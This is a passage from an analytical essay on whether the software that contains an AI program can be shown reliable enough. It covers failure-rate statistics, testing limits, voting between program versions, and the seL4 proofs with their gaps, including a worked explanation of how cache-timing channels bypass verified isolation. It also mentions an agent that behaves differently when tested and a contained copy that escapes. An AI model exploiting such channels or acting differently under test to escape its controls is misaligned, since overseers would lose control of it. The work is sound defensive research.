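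Rates vary this widely partly because programs branch. A run reaches a given piece of code only if it takes the right branch at every decision on the way. If each branch had an even chance, code behind 20 decisions would execute in about one run in a million. The probability of reaching a defect is thus a product of many factors, and products of many random factors tend toward a *log-normal distribution*, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. Bishop and Bloomfield report that this distribution fits Adams's data better than the model Adams used.

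Debugging tends to leave behind the defects that rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that the defects that cause failures most often tend to show up first, so programmers fix them first and each later repair improves reliability less. In one command and control system, the total running time was nearly twelve times as long by the 130th failure as by the 40th, but the average time between failures had grown less than fourfold.

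Bishop and Bloomfield turn this into a limit. A defect with failure rate λ escapes notice during t hours of use with probability e^(−λt), so its expected contribution to later failures is λe^(−λt) per hour. Frequent defects contribute little because they have almost certainly shown themselves and gone, and very rare ones contribute little because λ is tiny. The worst case is λ = 1/t, where the contribution is 1/(e·t). A program that began with N defects therefore has an expected failure rate of at most

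N / (e·t), with e ≈ 2.718.

A single controller in the running example had a budget of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour. If it starts with one defect, the formula guarantees that rate after 3.2 million hours of use, which is 366 years on one machine but 13 days on 10,000 machines. With 50 defects, 10,000 machines would need nearly two years. The guarantee holds only if someone notices every failure and corrects its cause at once, corrections don't affect other defects, and the pattern of inputs stays the same.

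Ordinary software often comes close enough to these conditions for companies to tolerate the remaining defects. A customer whose program crashes can restart it and report the problem, and the vendor can send the repair to everyone else. Adams concluded that most of the benefit of fixing defects in advance comes from a small number of frequent ones, found early. After that, the typical user was better off waiting for a problem than installing every available fix, because fixes introduce new errors.

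Repairs come too late for a controller whose first failure is irreversible, so even a very rare defect matters. A defect that causes one failure in 5,000 years adds 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, about a fifth of the single controller's allowed failure rate, so five such defects would use up nearly all of it. If 10,000 sites shared that allowed rate, one such defect would be about 2,000 times each site's share.

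### The record of certified avionics

The best evidence for what strict engineering can achieve comes from software in regular service. To certify an airliner, manufacturers must show that its software meets a dedicated standard (DO-178B at the time of these figures). In a 2000 paper, Littlewood and Strigini cite an analysis of US Federal Aviation Administration records that tentatively put failure rates in avionics software at between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁸ per hour. For some control and monitoring systems, they also cite estimates of 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour for functions that might affect safety.

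These rates would meet the budget for a single controller, but if 10,000 controllers shared that budget, the rates would be about 900 to 9,000 times too high for each one.

The avionics range covers only systems whose failures led the regulator to issue an airworthiness directive, an order to correct an unsafe condition. It leaves out software with no known failures, which may be better, and it misses failures that nobody recognized or reported. Littlewood and Strigini stress that it is difficult to extract trustworthy data from these records.

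They don't say how many flight hours the estimate is based on, but rates this low imply a very large number. A rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour means one expected failure in 100 million hours. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 calculations imply about that many flight hours for 1,000 aircraft over a 30-year lifetime. The Shuttle's software was built with great care, but the Shuttle flew too little to provide evidence on this scale. The National Academies' *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996) notes that its crews had never needed the backup flight software. By the end of that year the Shuttle had flown 80 missions, none longer than 18 days, so its total flight time was under 35,000 hours.

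The avionics figures also depend on pilots, who can often take over when a system malfunctions, and on the corrections that airlines make after serious failures. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the evidence of very high reliability came only after extremely long use, whereas the people who approve a critical system need assurance before it enters service. The inputs also came from weather, machinery and crews, and nobody was searching for the rare combination that would make the software fail.

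## Can testing show that a controller is reliable enough?

Before a controller enters service, the most direct evidence of its reliability would be a long, failure-free test under realistic conditions.

### How long the test must be

If a controller fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, its chance of getting through t hours without a failure is e^(−λt). Suppose an engineer wants to claim that the rate is below some limit r. A controller exactly at the limit would pass a test of t hours with probability e^(−rt), and a worse one would pass less often. The engineer therefore makes the test long enough to bring this probability down to 5%:

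e^(−rt) = 0.05, so t = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3/r.

If the controller passes, the engineer can claim a failure rate below r with 95% confidence. This means that a controller with a failure rate of r or higher would fail the test at least 95% of the time, not that this controller has a 95% chance of being good enough. For 99% confidence, the test takes about 4.6/r hours.

Showing that a controller meets the aviation target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour requires 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years on one machine. The single controller's budget of 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour requires about 3,000 years. Even a controller ten times more reliable than the limit has a 26% chance of not passing, because it may fail at least once during the test.

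Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made a similar calculation at NASA for a flight computer allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission, or about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. They calculated how long testers would wait, on average, to see one failure. The table compares their results with the failure-free tests for the other two targets.

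| Machines on test | Butler and Finelli: average wait for one failure at 10⁻¹⁰ per hour | Failure-free test for 10⁻⁹ per hour, 95% confidence | Failure-free test for 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years | 342,000 years | 2,980 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years | 34,200 years | 298 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years | 3,420 years | 30 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years | 34 years | 109 days |

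Butler and Finelli thought that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies, because fault-tolerant flight computers are expensive. Copies of a program on rented computers are cheap, so a company could well run a controller on 10,000 machines for 109 days. The machines must receive different inputs, because 10,000 machines that replay the same day's requests test no more than one machine does. A 109-day test would also miss defects that take longer to develop, such as a counter in the controller that overflows after a year of continuous running.

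Parallel testing also loses its advantage when the controller is widely deployed. To show with 95% confidence that the total risk is below 1%, the total failure-free test time must be about 300 times the total operating time it covers (3 divided by 0.01). If 10,000 sites will each run the controller for ten years, testing it on 10,000 machines would still take about 3,000 years.

### What a clean record is worth

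Confidence levels don't directly answer the question most people would ask, which is how likely the controller is to survive the next ten years. Littlewood and Strigini answered it in 1993 with Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it on the evidence. For an observer who knows nothing beyond the test, they treated all failure rates as equally plausible at the start. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving a further t hours is then

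t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If t equals t₀, the chance is one half, so a controller that has run for a year without failure has an even chance of running for another year without one, and a 1 in 11 chance of lasting ten more. To have a 99% chance of lasting ten more years, it would need to have run for 990 years without a failure. This is shorter than the 3,000 years above because this calculation averages over all possible failure rates, while the confidence rule is based on the highest acceptable rate. Neither test is feasible on a single machine.

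Littlewood and Strigini conceded that assuming complete ignorance is unrealistic, since engineers know something about how a program was written. They therefore asked what an observer would have to believe before a test to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that a system has an even chance of lasting a million hours. In their examples, the observer had to put that chance at between 46% and 50% before the test began, so the test added almost nothing.

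A development method's track record could justify a strong prior belief, but that also takes a lot of evidence. If a method has produced n successful systems in n attempts, and the observer began with no opinion, the expected chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes in ten attempts give 92%. Reaching 99% takes 98 successes without a failure, and each of those systems must have demonstrated the required reliability.

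### Extrapolating from repairs

Programmers normally fix a program when it fails a test, and it then fails less often. *Reliability-growth models* fit a curve to this improvement to estimate the reliability of the latest version. If the curve were trustworthy, engineers could claim a very low failure rate without waiting to observe it.

Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six experimental programs. In one, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth, and the logarithms of the figures lay roughly on a straight line. At ten inputs per second, the flight computer's target is 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. According to the fitted line, programmers would reach it after removing 23 bugs, but the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs, the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Fitting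 a curve doesn't shorten the time needed to find the rare bugs on which reliability growth depends.

A recent repair makes even a modest reliability target harder to demonstrate. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, points out that a repair can introduce a new defect of any severity, and that earlier failure records contain no information about that defect. The cautious course is to treat the repaired program as a new one and count only the failure-free time since the last change. Under that rule, the count restarts every time a controller is updated.

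### When the numbers are within reach

Testing looks more promising for software that responds to separate requests, because testers can send these much faster than they would arrive in use. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory can now quantify the reliability of some real programs. Their automated setup tested a control algorithm already in service, running 320 test cases per second on each processor core. Most of the running time went on the *oracle*, a second program that determines the right answer for each case. Without it, the algorithm could process about a million cases per second.

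If the controller in the running example receives one request per second, it will handle 315 million requests over ten years. A 1% total risk of failure then allows a failure probability of about 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ per request. Showing this with 95% confidence requires 94 billion test requests without a failure. At Ashmore's speed, which includes running the oracle, a 32-core computer would finish in three and a half months.

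Some programs have few enough possible inputs to test them all. Ashmore's example takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags, which makes 134 million combinations. The same 32 cores could run them all in under four hours. For a monitor, it may be enough to test every input on which it must act. If the operating system accepted only a few million distinct connection requests, testers could send them all and check that the controller blocks each one. This would reveal the forgotten obsolete request if the testers generated the list from the operating system and not from the programmers' notes. But a request that contains a 16-byte file name has more than 10³⁸ possible values, which is too many to test.

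Ashmore wants even rough figures because analysts otherwise invent them. Suppose a program and a mechanical part back each other up, and the system fails if both fail or if a third part does. The mechanical part has a failure rate of 10⁻² and the third part 10⁻⁵. If analysts give the software an implausible 10⁻³¹, the third part looks like the weak point, and engineers will spend their effort there. But if the evidence supports only 10⁻² for the software, the chance that the program and the mechanical part both fail is 10⁻⁴, ten times the third part's failure rate.

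Ashmore acknowledges that the fast tests have limits. If the requirement is a failure rate per hour for software that must respond in real time, the number of tests has to be converted back into hours, and millions of hours of testing are hardly plausible. Butler and Finelli add that checking an answer often takes longer than computing it. Three and a half months of testing would be enough for the controller only if its failures depend on the requests it receives, and not on timing or on the effects of running for years.

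The test requests must also resemble those in actual use. Littlewood notes that nobody knows how to test a program in one environment and calculate its reliability in another. An engineer who records a week of an AI agent's requests and generates billions of similar ones learns how the controller handles that week's behavior. A new version of the agent, or one that behaves differently when it recognizes a test, may send requests that are rare or absent in the sample.

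### Software that nobody could rehearse

Computer scientists argued over an extreme case of this problem in 1985. President Reagan had called for a defense that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete", and the Strategic Defense Initiative was studying how to build one. The defense's software would have to detect an attack, track the missiles, tell warheads from decoys and direct the weapons. David Parnas, who had worked for more than eight years on software for military aircraft, resigned from the program's computing panel that June.

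Parnas (1985) argued in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* that nobody could ever have good reason to trust the software for a missile defense system. Its designers would have to make assumptions about enemy weapons, which the enemy could invalidate on the day of the attack. Nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before the war, and the war would be too short for programmers to correct anything. He knew of no large software system that had gone into use without extensive realistic testing, and even military software that had passed such tests had failed in battle.

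Parnas also explained why engineers can extrapolate more safely from tests of a bridge than from tests of a program. Continuous functions describe a bridge's behavior, so a small change in load causes a small change in strain, and engineers can infer what happens between a few measured loads. A program has an enormous number of discrete states, and changing one bit can make it behave completely differently. A successful test therefore gives little assurance that the program will work on a nearby input.

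The panel he had left disagreed with his conclusion but shared some of his premises. The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985) accepted that software faces "inflexible limits" in complexity and reliability. It proposed to work within those limits by redesigning the whole defense so that its parts needed little coordination. Engineers could then test a few parts and infer how the full system would perform. For early versions, the group also lowered the standard of success from near perfection to stopping enough warheads to make a Soviet planner doubt that an attack would succeed. The AI pioneer John McCarthy argued instead, in a draft reply titled *Computing for SDI* (1985), that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs.

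Eastport's argument about design applies fairly well to containment. A small controller with few connections to other software is easier to test than a large one with many, though results for the parts extend to the whole only if the parts don't share a defect. The lower standard of reliability for missile defense is not enough for containment. A defense that stops most warheads still saves cities, but a controller that blocks most escapes achieves much less if a single escaped copy can make more. McCarthy's objection is about proof and doesn't answer Parnas's point about testing.

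### Several programs and a vote

Engineers protect aircraft against hardware faults by installing three computers and following the majority. *N-version programming*, which dates from the late 1970s, applies this idea to software defects. Separate teams write N programs from the same specification, and a voter compares their outputs. If three programs each fail independently on one input in a million, the chance that at least two fail on the same input is about 3 × 10⁻¹². At one input per second, Butler and Finelli calculate a failure rate of about 10⁻⁸ per hour, based on tests that a laboratory could run. Without independence, they say the rate could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻² per hour.

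John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from one specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a carefully checked reference program.

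Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, while independent failures at the observed rates would have produced about 126 such inputs. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed. The researchers rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in mathematics but not in arithmetic with limited precision. Others overlooked one of the possible arrangements when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. Programmers at different universities made the same mistakes, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of them.

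Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students argued that the experiment had not measured N-version programming as UCLA practiced it, because it had used a casual process, classroom programmers, a small problem and too little testing. In their own experiment with six programs, only two of the 82 faults removed before acceptance were identical.

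In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They also thought the critics were wrong to count identical faults. Programs defeat a voter when they fail on the same input, and different faults can cause that, so a count of identical faults cannot establish independence. UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which in their view left less room for the programs to differ. A NASA study of 20 programs had also rejected independence, and its team included one of the critics.

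The reply is convincing on independence, but voting still helped in the experiment, and Knight and Leveson never claimed that their results showed it to be useless. Groups of three of their programs failed on about one input in 25,000, compared with one in 1,400 for a single program, so voting made the system about 18 times more reliable. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed on roughly one input in 900,000, an improvement of more than 600 times.

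For a very reliable controller, nobody could measure in advance how many times more often its programs fail together than they would if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, joint failures would occur at a rate of around 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If the true rate were 10⁻⁷, a thousand times higher, a 100-year test would probably still reveal no joint failures.

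Cost used to be another obstacle, since N programs cost about N times as much as one. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with many versions again now that language models write programs cheaply. Programs written by one model, or by models trained on much the same text, may well share mistakes. Cheaper programs make it easier to repeat Knight and Leveson's experiment, but ruling out rare joint failures still takes just as long a test.

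### A backup that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case in which engineers can multiply two probabilities with much better justification. The case came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to believe it has no defects. The secondary system is hard-wired and does much less, so it might have no design flaws. Littlewood and Rushby call such a backup "possibly perfect". If it is perfect, no design flaw will make it fail dangerously, however long it operates.

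Let p_A be the chance that the primary system fails when a dangerous situation calls on it, and p_B the probability that the backup is imperfect. A perfect backup always saves the situation. Littlewood and Rushby assume, pessimistically, that an imperfect one fails every time the primary does. The chance that both fail on a given demand is then at most

p_A × p_B.

If p_A is 10⁻⁴ and p_B is 1%, the bound is 10⁻⁶. Testers would need 4.6 million demands without a failure to support that figure directly at 99% confidence. Supporting 10⁻⁴ for the primary system takes 46,000 failure-free demands, and Littlewood reports that engineers ran a test of that size on the Sizewell software.

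Multiplying p_A by p_B requires a weaker kind of independence than N-version programming does. Two fallible programs tend to fail together because some inputs are hard for both. But whether the backup contains a flaw anywhere is a fixed fact about its design and doesn't vary with the input. So if p_A and p_B are known, learning that the backup is flawed gives no further information about whether the primary system will fail on a given demand.

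In the running example, the 10,000-line controller could be the primary system, with a much smaller program behind it that also blocks connections. Suppose the contained program attempts one connection a day, or 3,650 in ten years. A controller with p_A = 10⁻⁴ has a 31% chance of letting at least one through. If the backup has a 99% chance of being perfect, the chance that a connection opens falls to 0.31%, which is within the 1% budget. Leaving aside flaws that both programs share, the risk stays at or below 1% however many attempts the contained program makes, whereas with a constant failure rate it would keep rising with each attempt.

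In practice, nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and doubts about one may go with doubts about the other. Suppose assessors think it equally likely that the developers were skilled, with values of 10⁻⁵ and 0.1%, or careless, with 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.9%. The averages are still 10⁻⁴ and 1%, but the chance of joint failure is 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, almost twice the product of the averages. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a separate term, C, for faults common to both systems, such as a requirement that everyone misunderstood:

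C + p_A × p_B.

They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value for C. The total in the nuclear example then rises from 10⁻⁶ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, and nearly all of it comes from the common faults. Cutting the chance that the backup is imperfect from 1% to 0.01% would reduce the total by only 9%.

Testing can support the claim about the primary system, but it provides little evidence that the backup is perfect. One dangerous failure would disprove perfection, but a backup with a very rare flaw would probably also pass every test. Littlewood and Rushby therefore look for most of the evidence of perfection in a simple design, a specification that captures the critical requirements, and a formal proof that the program meets it.

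## What does a mathematical proof of a controller establish?

*Formal verification* is a machine-checked mathematical proof that software meets its specification. A test shows what a program does with one input, while a proof can cover every input. *seL4*, first published in 2009, illustrates the difference with a program that divides x by y if x is less than y, and y by x otherwise. Two tests, one with x = 4 and y = 2 and one with x = 8 and y = 16, run every line and take both branches. But the program still divides by zero when x = −1 and y = 0, and when x = 0 and y = −1. Anyone trying to prove that it never divides by zero would get stuck on these cases.

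seL4 was the first operating-system kernel with a proof of correctness. A kernel runs with full control of the hardware, so a single defect in it can do any amount of damage. seL4 is a *microkernel*, which keeps only the functions that need this control and runs everything else, including device drivers, as ordinary programs. It does much the same job as the controller in the running example. A program can use a stretch of memory or a message channel only if it holds a *capability*, a token that identifies the object and the access it allows.

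### From specification to machine code

The seL4 proof connects four descriptions of the same kernel. The table shows how each one treats the choice of which program to run next.

| Description | What it states | Choice of the next program |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | What each operation does | Any program that is ready to run |
| Executable specification | How each operation works | The ready program with the highest priority, with equals taking turns |
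| C code | The source code that programmers wrote | A search through queues built from arrays and pointers |
| Binary | The instructions that the processor executes | The same search in machine instructions |

Each description *refines* the one above it, meaning that it allows only behavior that the higher one allows. To prove this, engineers define a relation R that matches states of the lower description with states of the higher one. They show that whenever R matches a lower state s with a higher state σ, and the kernel can step from s to s′, the higher description allows a step from σ to some σ′ that R matches with s′. If the starting states match and every step preserves the match, then runs of any length match, so a finite proof can cover infinitely many runs.

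The 2009 proof connected the first three descriptions. It is about 200,000 lines long and was written in Isabelle/HOL, a program whose *proof checker* accepts or rejects each step. Later work added the link to the binary on some types of processor. In *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues explain that an automatic tool compares the compiled instructions with the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. If the compiler mistranslates something, the comparison normally fails and engineers can correct the mistake.

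### What the theorems say

Refinement rules out many common defects. It shows that the kernel never crashes, that every request to it eventually finishes, and that a program that sends it invalid input gets the specified error message. But it doesn't show that the specification itself is secure, so the developers proved security theorems about the specification separately.

In *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, Sewell, Winwood and colleagues proved *integrity*, meaning that a program can change only what the access policy allows. A companion theorem limits how far a program's authority can grow, so a program cannot get around this restriction by acquiring new permissions.

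In another paper titled *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved an *information-flow* theorem for 8,830 lines of the kernel's C code. Under this theorem, a program cannot learn what separated programs are doing, either by reading their memory or by inferring it from data the kernel stores. According to 2013 slides from NICTA, the Australian research center where the team worked, the theorem applies only if devices cannot access memory directly or interrupt the processor, and the communication channels between partitions stay fixed.

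Confidentiality needed extra care because refinement doesn't always preserve it. The abstract specification lets the kernel run any program that is ready. A kernel could satisfy that specification and still leak a secret bit by using the bit to choose between two ready programs. One run alone does not reveal the leak, as in Schneider's example of the published salary.

Suppose the company in the running example moves its program onto seL4 and gives it a capability to read the data store but none to reach the network driver. The integrity theorem then rules out every way the program could change the driver's state through the kernel. The programmers no longer need a complete list of connection requests, so the obsolete request they forgot is no longer a danger. The company could still grant the wrong capability, in which case the theorem would still hold but the kernel would be enforcing a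 bad policy.

### Why the theorem covers every possible program

The proof covers the programs that run on the kernel without describing them. Its model allows a program to change any memory it has permission to write to, in any way, between kernel requests. The developers say that this includes all possible behavior, "be they benign, buggy, or malicious". The theorem covers every sequence of memory changes and requests a program could choose, including the cleverer ones that a highly intelligent program would choose.

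Undecidability is therefore no obstacle. Unlike a failure rate, the guarantee also doesn't depend on how often unusual requests turn up.

*Mathematically Verified Software Kernels* (Potts, Bourquin and colleagues, 2014) bases a method for designing whole systems on this result. Engineers divide a system into a few trusted components and a much larger untrusted part. They verify the trusted components and treat the untrusted ones as malicious, assuming only that they cannot perform operations outside their authority. The kernel's proof supports this assumption.

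The theorem covers every sequence of actions that its model can represent. A program could still exploit an effect the model leaves out, such as the time an operation takes.

### What the proof assumes

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists these gaps. The table compares the list with the assumptions of the original proof.

| Assumption | In the original proof | Later status |
|---|---|---|
| The compiler translates the C code correctly | Assumed | Proved for the kernel's binary on some processors |
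| The assembly code is correct | Assumed | Still assumed for about 340 lines on Arm, which people review by hand |
| The start-up code leaves the kernel in a correct state | Assumed for about 1,200 lines | Still assumed, though the team proved an earlier version of its design |
| The hardware behaves as the model predicts | Assumed | Still assumed |
| The kernel manages caches and address translation correctly | Assumed | Still assumed, with research under way |
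| The kernel's own view of memory is consistent | Argued partly by hand | Still argued partly by hand |
| Devices do not overwrite the kernel's memory | Not listed separately | Engineers must exclude such devices or verify their drivers |
| Only one processor core runs the kernel | Required | Multicore proof under way, according to Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* |
| No information leaks through timing | Outside the model | Known to be false in general |

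The defect densities given earlier can be used to estimate roughly how much the proof helps. Suppose the proof covered all of the running example's controller except the same 1,540 lines of start-up and assembly code. At one defect per thousand lines, those lines have a 21% chance of containing no defects, compared with 0.005% for all 10,000 lines. At the defect density of SHOLIS, the helicopter-landing system, the chance rises from 11% to 71%. The start-up code also finishes before the contained program begins, so that program can exploit a defect there only if the defect leaves the system in a faulty state. These estimates assume that the specification and the proof's other assumptions are correct.

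Some of the assumptions are easier to check than the code they replace. Engineers can read 340 lines of assembly repeatedly, and they can remove a device that writes to memory. The assumption about hardware is much harder to check, because a modern processor is very complex and its manufacturer keeps many details secret. In January 2018, for example, researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many processors that let ordinary programs read the operating system's memory.

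### How a timing channel gets past the proof

Processors keep recently used data in a *cache*, a small memory that is much faster than the main one. Suppose programs A and B take turns on one processor. A fills part of the cache with its own data. When B runs, its memory accesses push some of A's data out of the cache. A then times how long it takes to read its data again, and the slow reads indicate which part of memory B used. If which part B uses depends on a secret, A can recover the secret, even though both programs accessed only memory they were allowed to use.

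The seL4 theorem doesn't rule out leaks through timing channels, because the original verification "has no concept of time" (*Can We Prove Time Protection?*, 2019).

*Time Protection* (2018) proposed mechanisms for closing such channels and tested them in seL4 on Arm and x86 processors. The kernel gives each program its own part of the larger caches. Whenever it switches programs, it resets the small caches and similar hardware inside the processor core. The reset time can depend on what the last program did, so the kernel makes every switch last equally long. If resetting takes between 20 and 50 microseconds, the kernel always waits until 50 have passed. Lampson's proposal to control a confined program's visible speed worked similarly.

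These measures replace the false assumption that timing leaks nothing with the narrower assumption that the hardware lets the kernel divide or reset every shared part of the processor whose contents affect timing. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* argues that a proof is feasible for hardware that meets this requirement. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) formalized the mechanisms but noted that no one had yet proved the absence of timing channels.

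The proof was still incomplete in June 2026. Sison (2026), in *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4*, reports that the original plan would have broken the existing proofs in more than 685 places, beyond those the team had already repaired. The team has since changed its approach and is working through the abstract specification before moving on to the C code.

One-way communication is also difficult to enforce. The running example depends on it, because data must reach the contained program while nothing comes back. If both sides share a page of memory, the receiver's reads change what is in the cache, and the sender can measure the effect. Sison describes three software remedies. Copying the data is slow, setting aside part of the cache wastes space, and an attempt to reset the cache selectively still leaked. The team is now using an experimental processor with hardware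 support for such resets.

### How verified software performs under attack and test

DARPA, the US defense research agency, tested seL4 against human attackers in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program. One test vehicle was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Engineers ran its critical functions and an ordinary Linux system in separate partitions on seL4. A red team of attackers received full administrator access to the Linux partition, as if an earlier attack had succeeded. According to Klein and colleagues, the red team could not break out of the partition or harm the rest of the system.

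The same red team had successfully attacked baseline versions of the test vehicles, so its failure was not simply due to a lack of skill. But engineers had also redesigned the software around the partitions, so the trial doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the proof. Klein and colleagues say the trial indicates a realistic scenario but does not prove security.

Compilers allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can give verified and unverified ones the same tests. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) built Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. They found errors in every compiler they tested. In CompCert, which has a proof that it preserves the meaning of the programs it compiles, the errors were only in the parts that the proof didn't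 cover. The study is strong evidence that proof removes defects from the code it covers.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified systems in which several computers cooperate over a network. They found 16 bugs, all outside the proved code, in the specifications, the verification tools, or the code that connected the verified part to the network and the operating system. Such bugs would harm users just as much as errors in the proved code.

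AI-written proofs have so far followed the same pattern. *Infosec Decoded Season 6 #27* (sambowne and Spindler, 2026) reports that AI agents proved lean-zip, a data-compression program, correct. Automated testing with Claude then found two bugs in 105 million runs, both outside the verified code. One involved behavior nobody had specified, and the other was in the runtime, the supporting software that compiled Lean programs rely on.

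Much of the newest work proves narrower properties. *ProofStudio* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove that 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries don't crash, given stated limits on their inputs and assumptions about how they run. A function that never crashes can still return a wrong answer. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, therefore wants people to name the properties they proved and the parts they trusted instead of calling software "formally verified". Potts and colleagues recommended something similar twelve years earlier, but there are now too many proofs for readers to rely on the reputation of a few research groups.

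### When the proof checker is wrong

A defect in a proof checker can be worse than one in the controller, because it can invalidate any number of proofs. A checker that accepts a proof of a contradiction will accept a proof of any claim, including the claim that the controller never opens a connection. A checker is *sound* if it accepts only valid proofs. Designers keep the critical part of a checker small for the same reason Anderson wanted a small reference monitor.

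In July 2026, people using AI found serious errors in the checker of Lean, a widely used system for writing proofs. On July 22, Lean (2026) released a correction for a bug that could make the checker accept any statement as proved. Patrick Hulin had found the bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about a simple procedure on whole numbers. Lean accepted the disproof because of another error in the checker. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), traced this error to a missing check. His team submitted a correction within an hour of receiving a reduced version of the problem.

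The false disproof also passed nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language. The copy used was a week old and contained an unrelated error that its developer had since fixed. Knight and Leveson had warned that programs could fail together in this way because of different faults. De Moura reports that Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the AI had seen the nanoda bug report.

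In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) doubts that independent checkers are worthwhile. He wrote that he knew of no case where one had caught an error that the main checker missed. He also noted that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle, the system used for the seL4 proof. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI system at OpenAI had found more mistakes in Lean's checker and that nanoda, an independent checker, had caught all of them. This is good evidence that a second checker helps, although the Collatz case shows that it can fail too.

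Parts of a proof system other than the checker can also mislead people. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes how an error in Lean's text-handling code made a nonsensical proof appear on screen with marks of approval. The error was not a soundness bug in the checker.

Only programs that bypass Lean's normal way of entering proofs could trigger the July bugs, so an honest engineer was unlikely to trigger one by accident. The danger is greater when the author of a proof benefits from having it accepted. According to *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026), a later release of Lean fixed three more soundness problems that OpenAI had found through adversarial testing with AI. An OpenAI agent turned one of them into two proofs of a contradiction.

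Lean's developers have responded by verifying the checker itself. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a new checker, con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. The existing Lean checker checked that proof, so some circularity remains, and an error in the compiler or runtime could still affect con-leche. The team therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, a different programming language, and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. A bad proof would now probably need to exploit errors in two separate sets of tools to be accepted.

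Even a perfect proof checker relies on its axioms being consistent. For a safety property, such as never opening a connection, consistency is enough. If the controller could open a connection, it would do so in some finite run, which the theory could confirm by calculation. The theory would then contradict itself if it also proved that no connection ever opens. A consistent theory therefore cannot prove a false safety claim about the model. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Mathematicians have relied on the standard axioms for about a century without finding a contradiction, so inconsistency is probably the smallest risk an engineer faces.

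### Fetzer's objection

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that no proof can guarantee what a computer will do. In his view, proofs can establish facts about an algorithm, which is an abstract structure, but what a program does on a physical machine depends on cause and effect, and people can learn about that only from experience. He thought that talk of proving programs correct confused the algorithm with the running program.

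Ten computer scientists, including Nancy Leveson, protested in a letter to the journal that Fetzer had attacked a claim verification researchers did not make. The logician Jon Barwise replied that the gap between a mathematical model and the thing it describes exists throughout applied mathematics. Engineers also reason about a model when they calculate the strength of a bridge.

Fetzer's distinction between proving something about a model and proving it about a physical machine is now standard among the program verification researchers he criticized. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* states that a proof of safety is a proof about a model of execution, and the seL4 developers warn that their proof doesn't apply if a cosmic ray changes the memory. Real machines can also do things that a model left out, as timing channels and Meltdown show.

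His argument does not make proof less useful than testing, because testing also relies on assumptions. Klein and colleagues point out that engineers rarely test on the exact system they will deploy, and that test inputs have to resemble real ones. A proof needs no assumption about the program's inputs, and it leaves a list of physical assumptions that engineers can investigate separately.

### How much confidence a proof can justify

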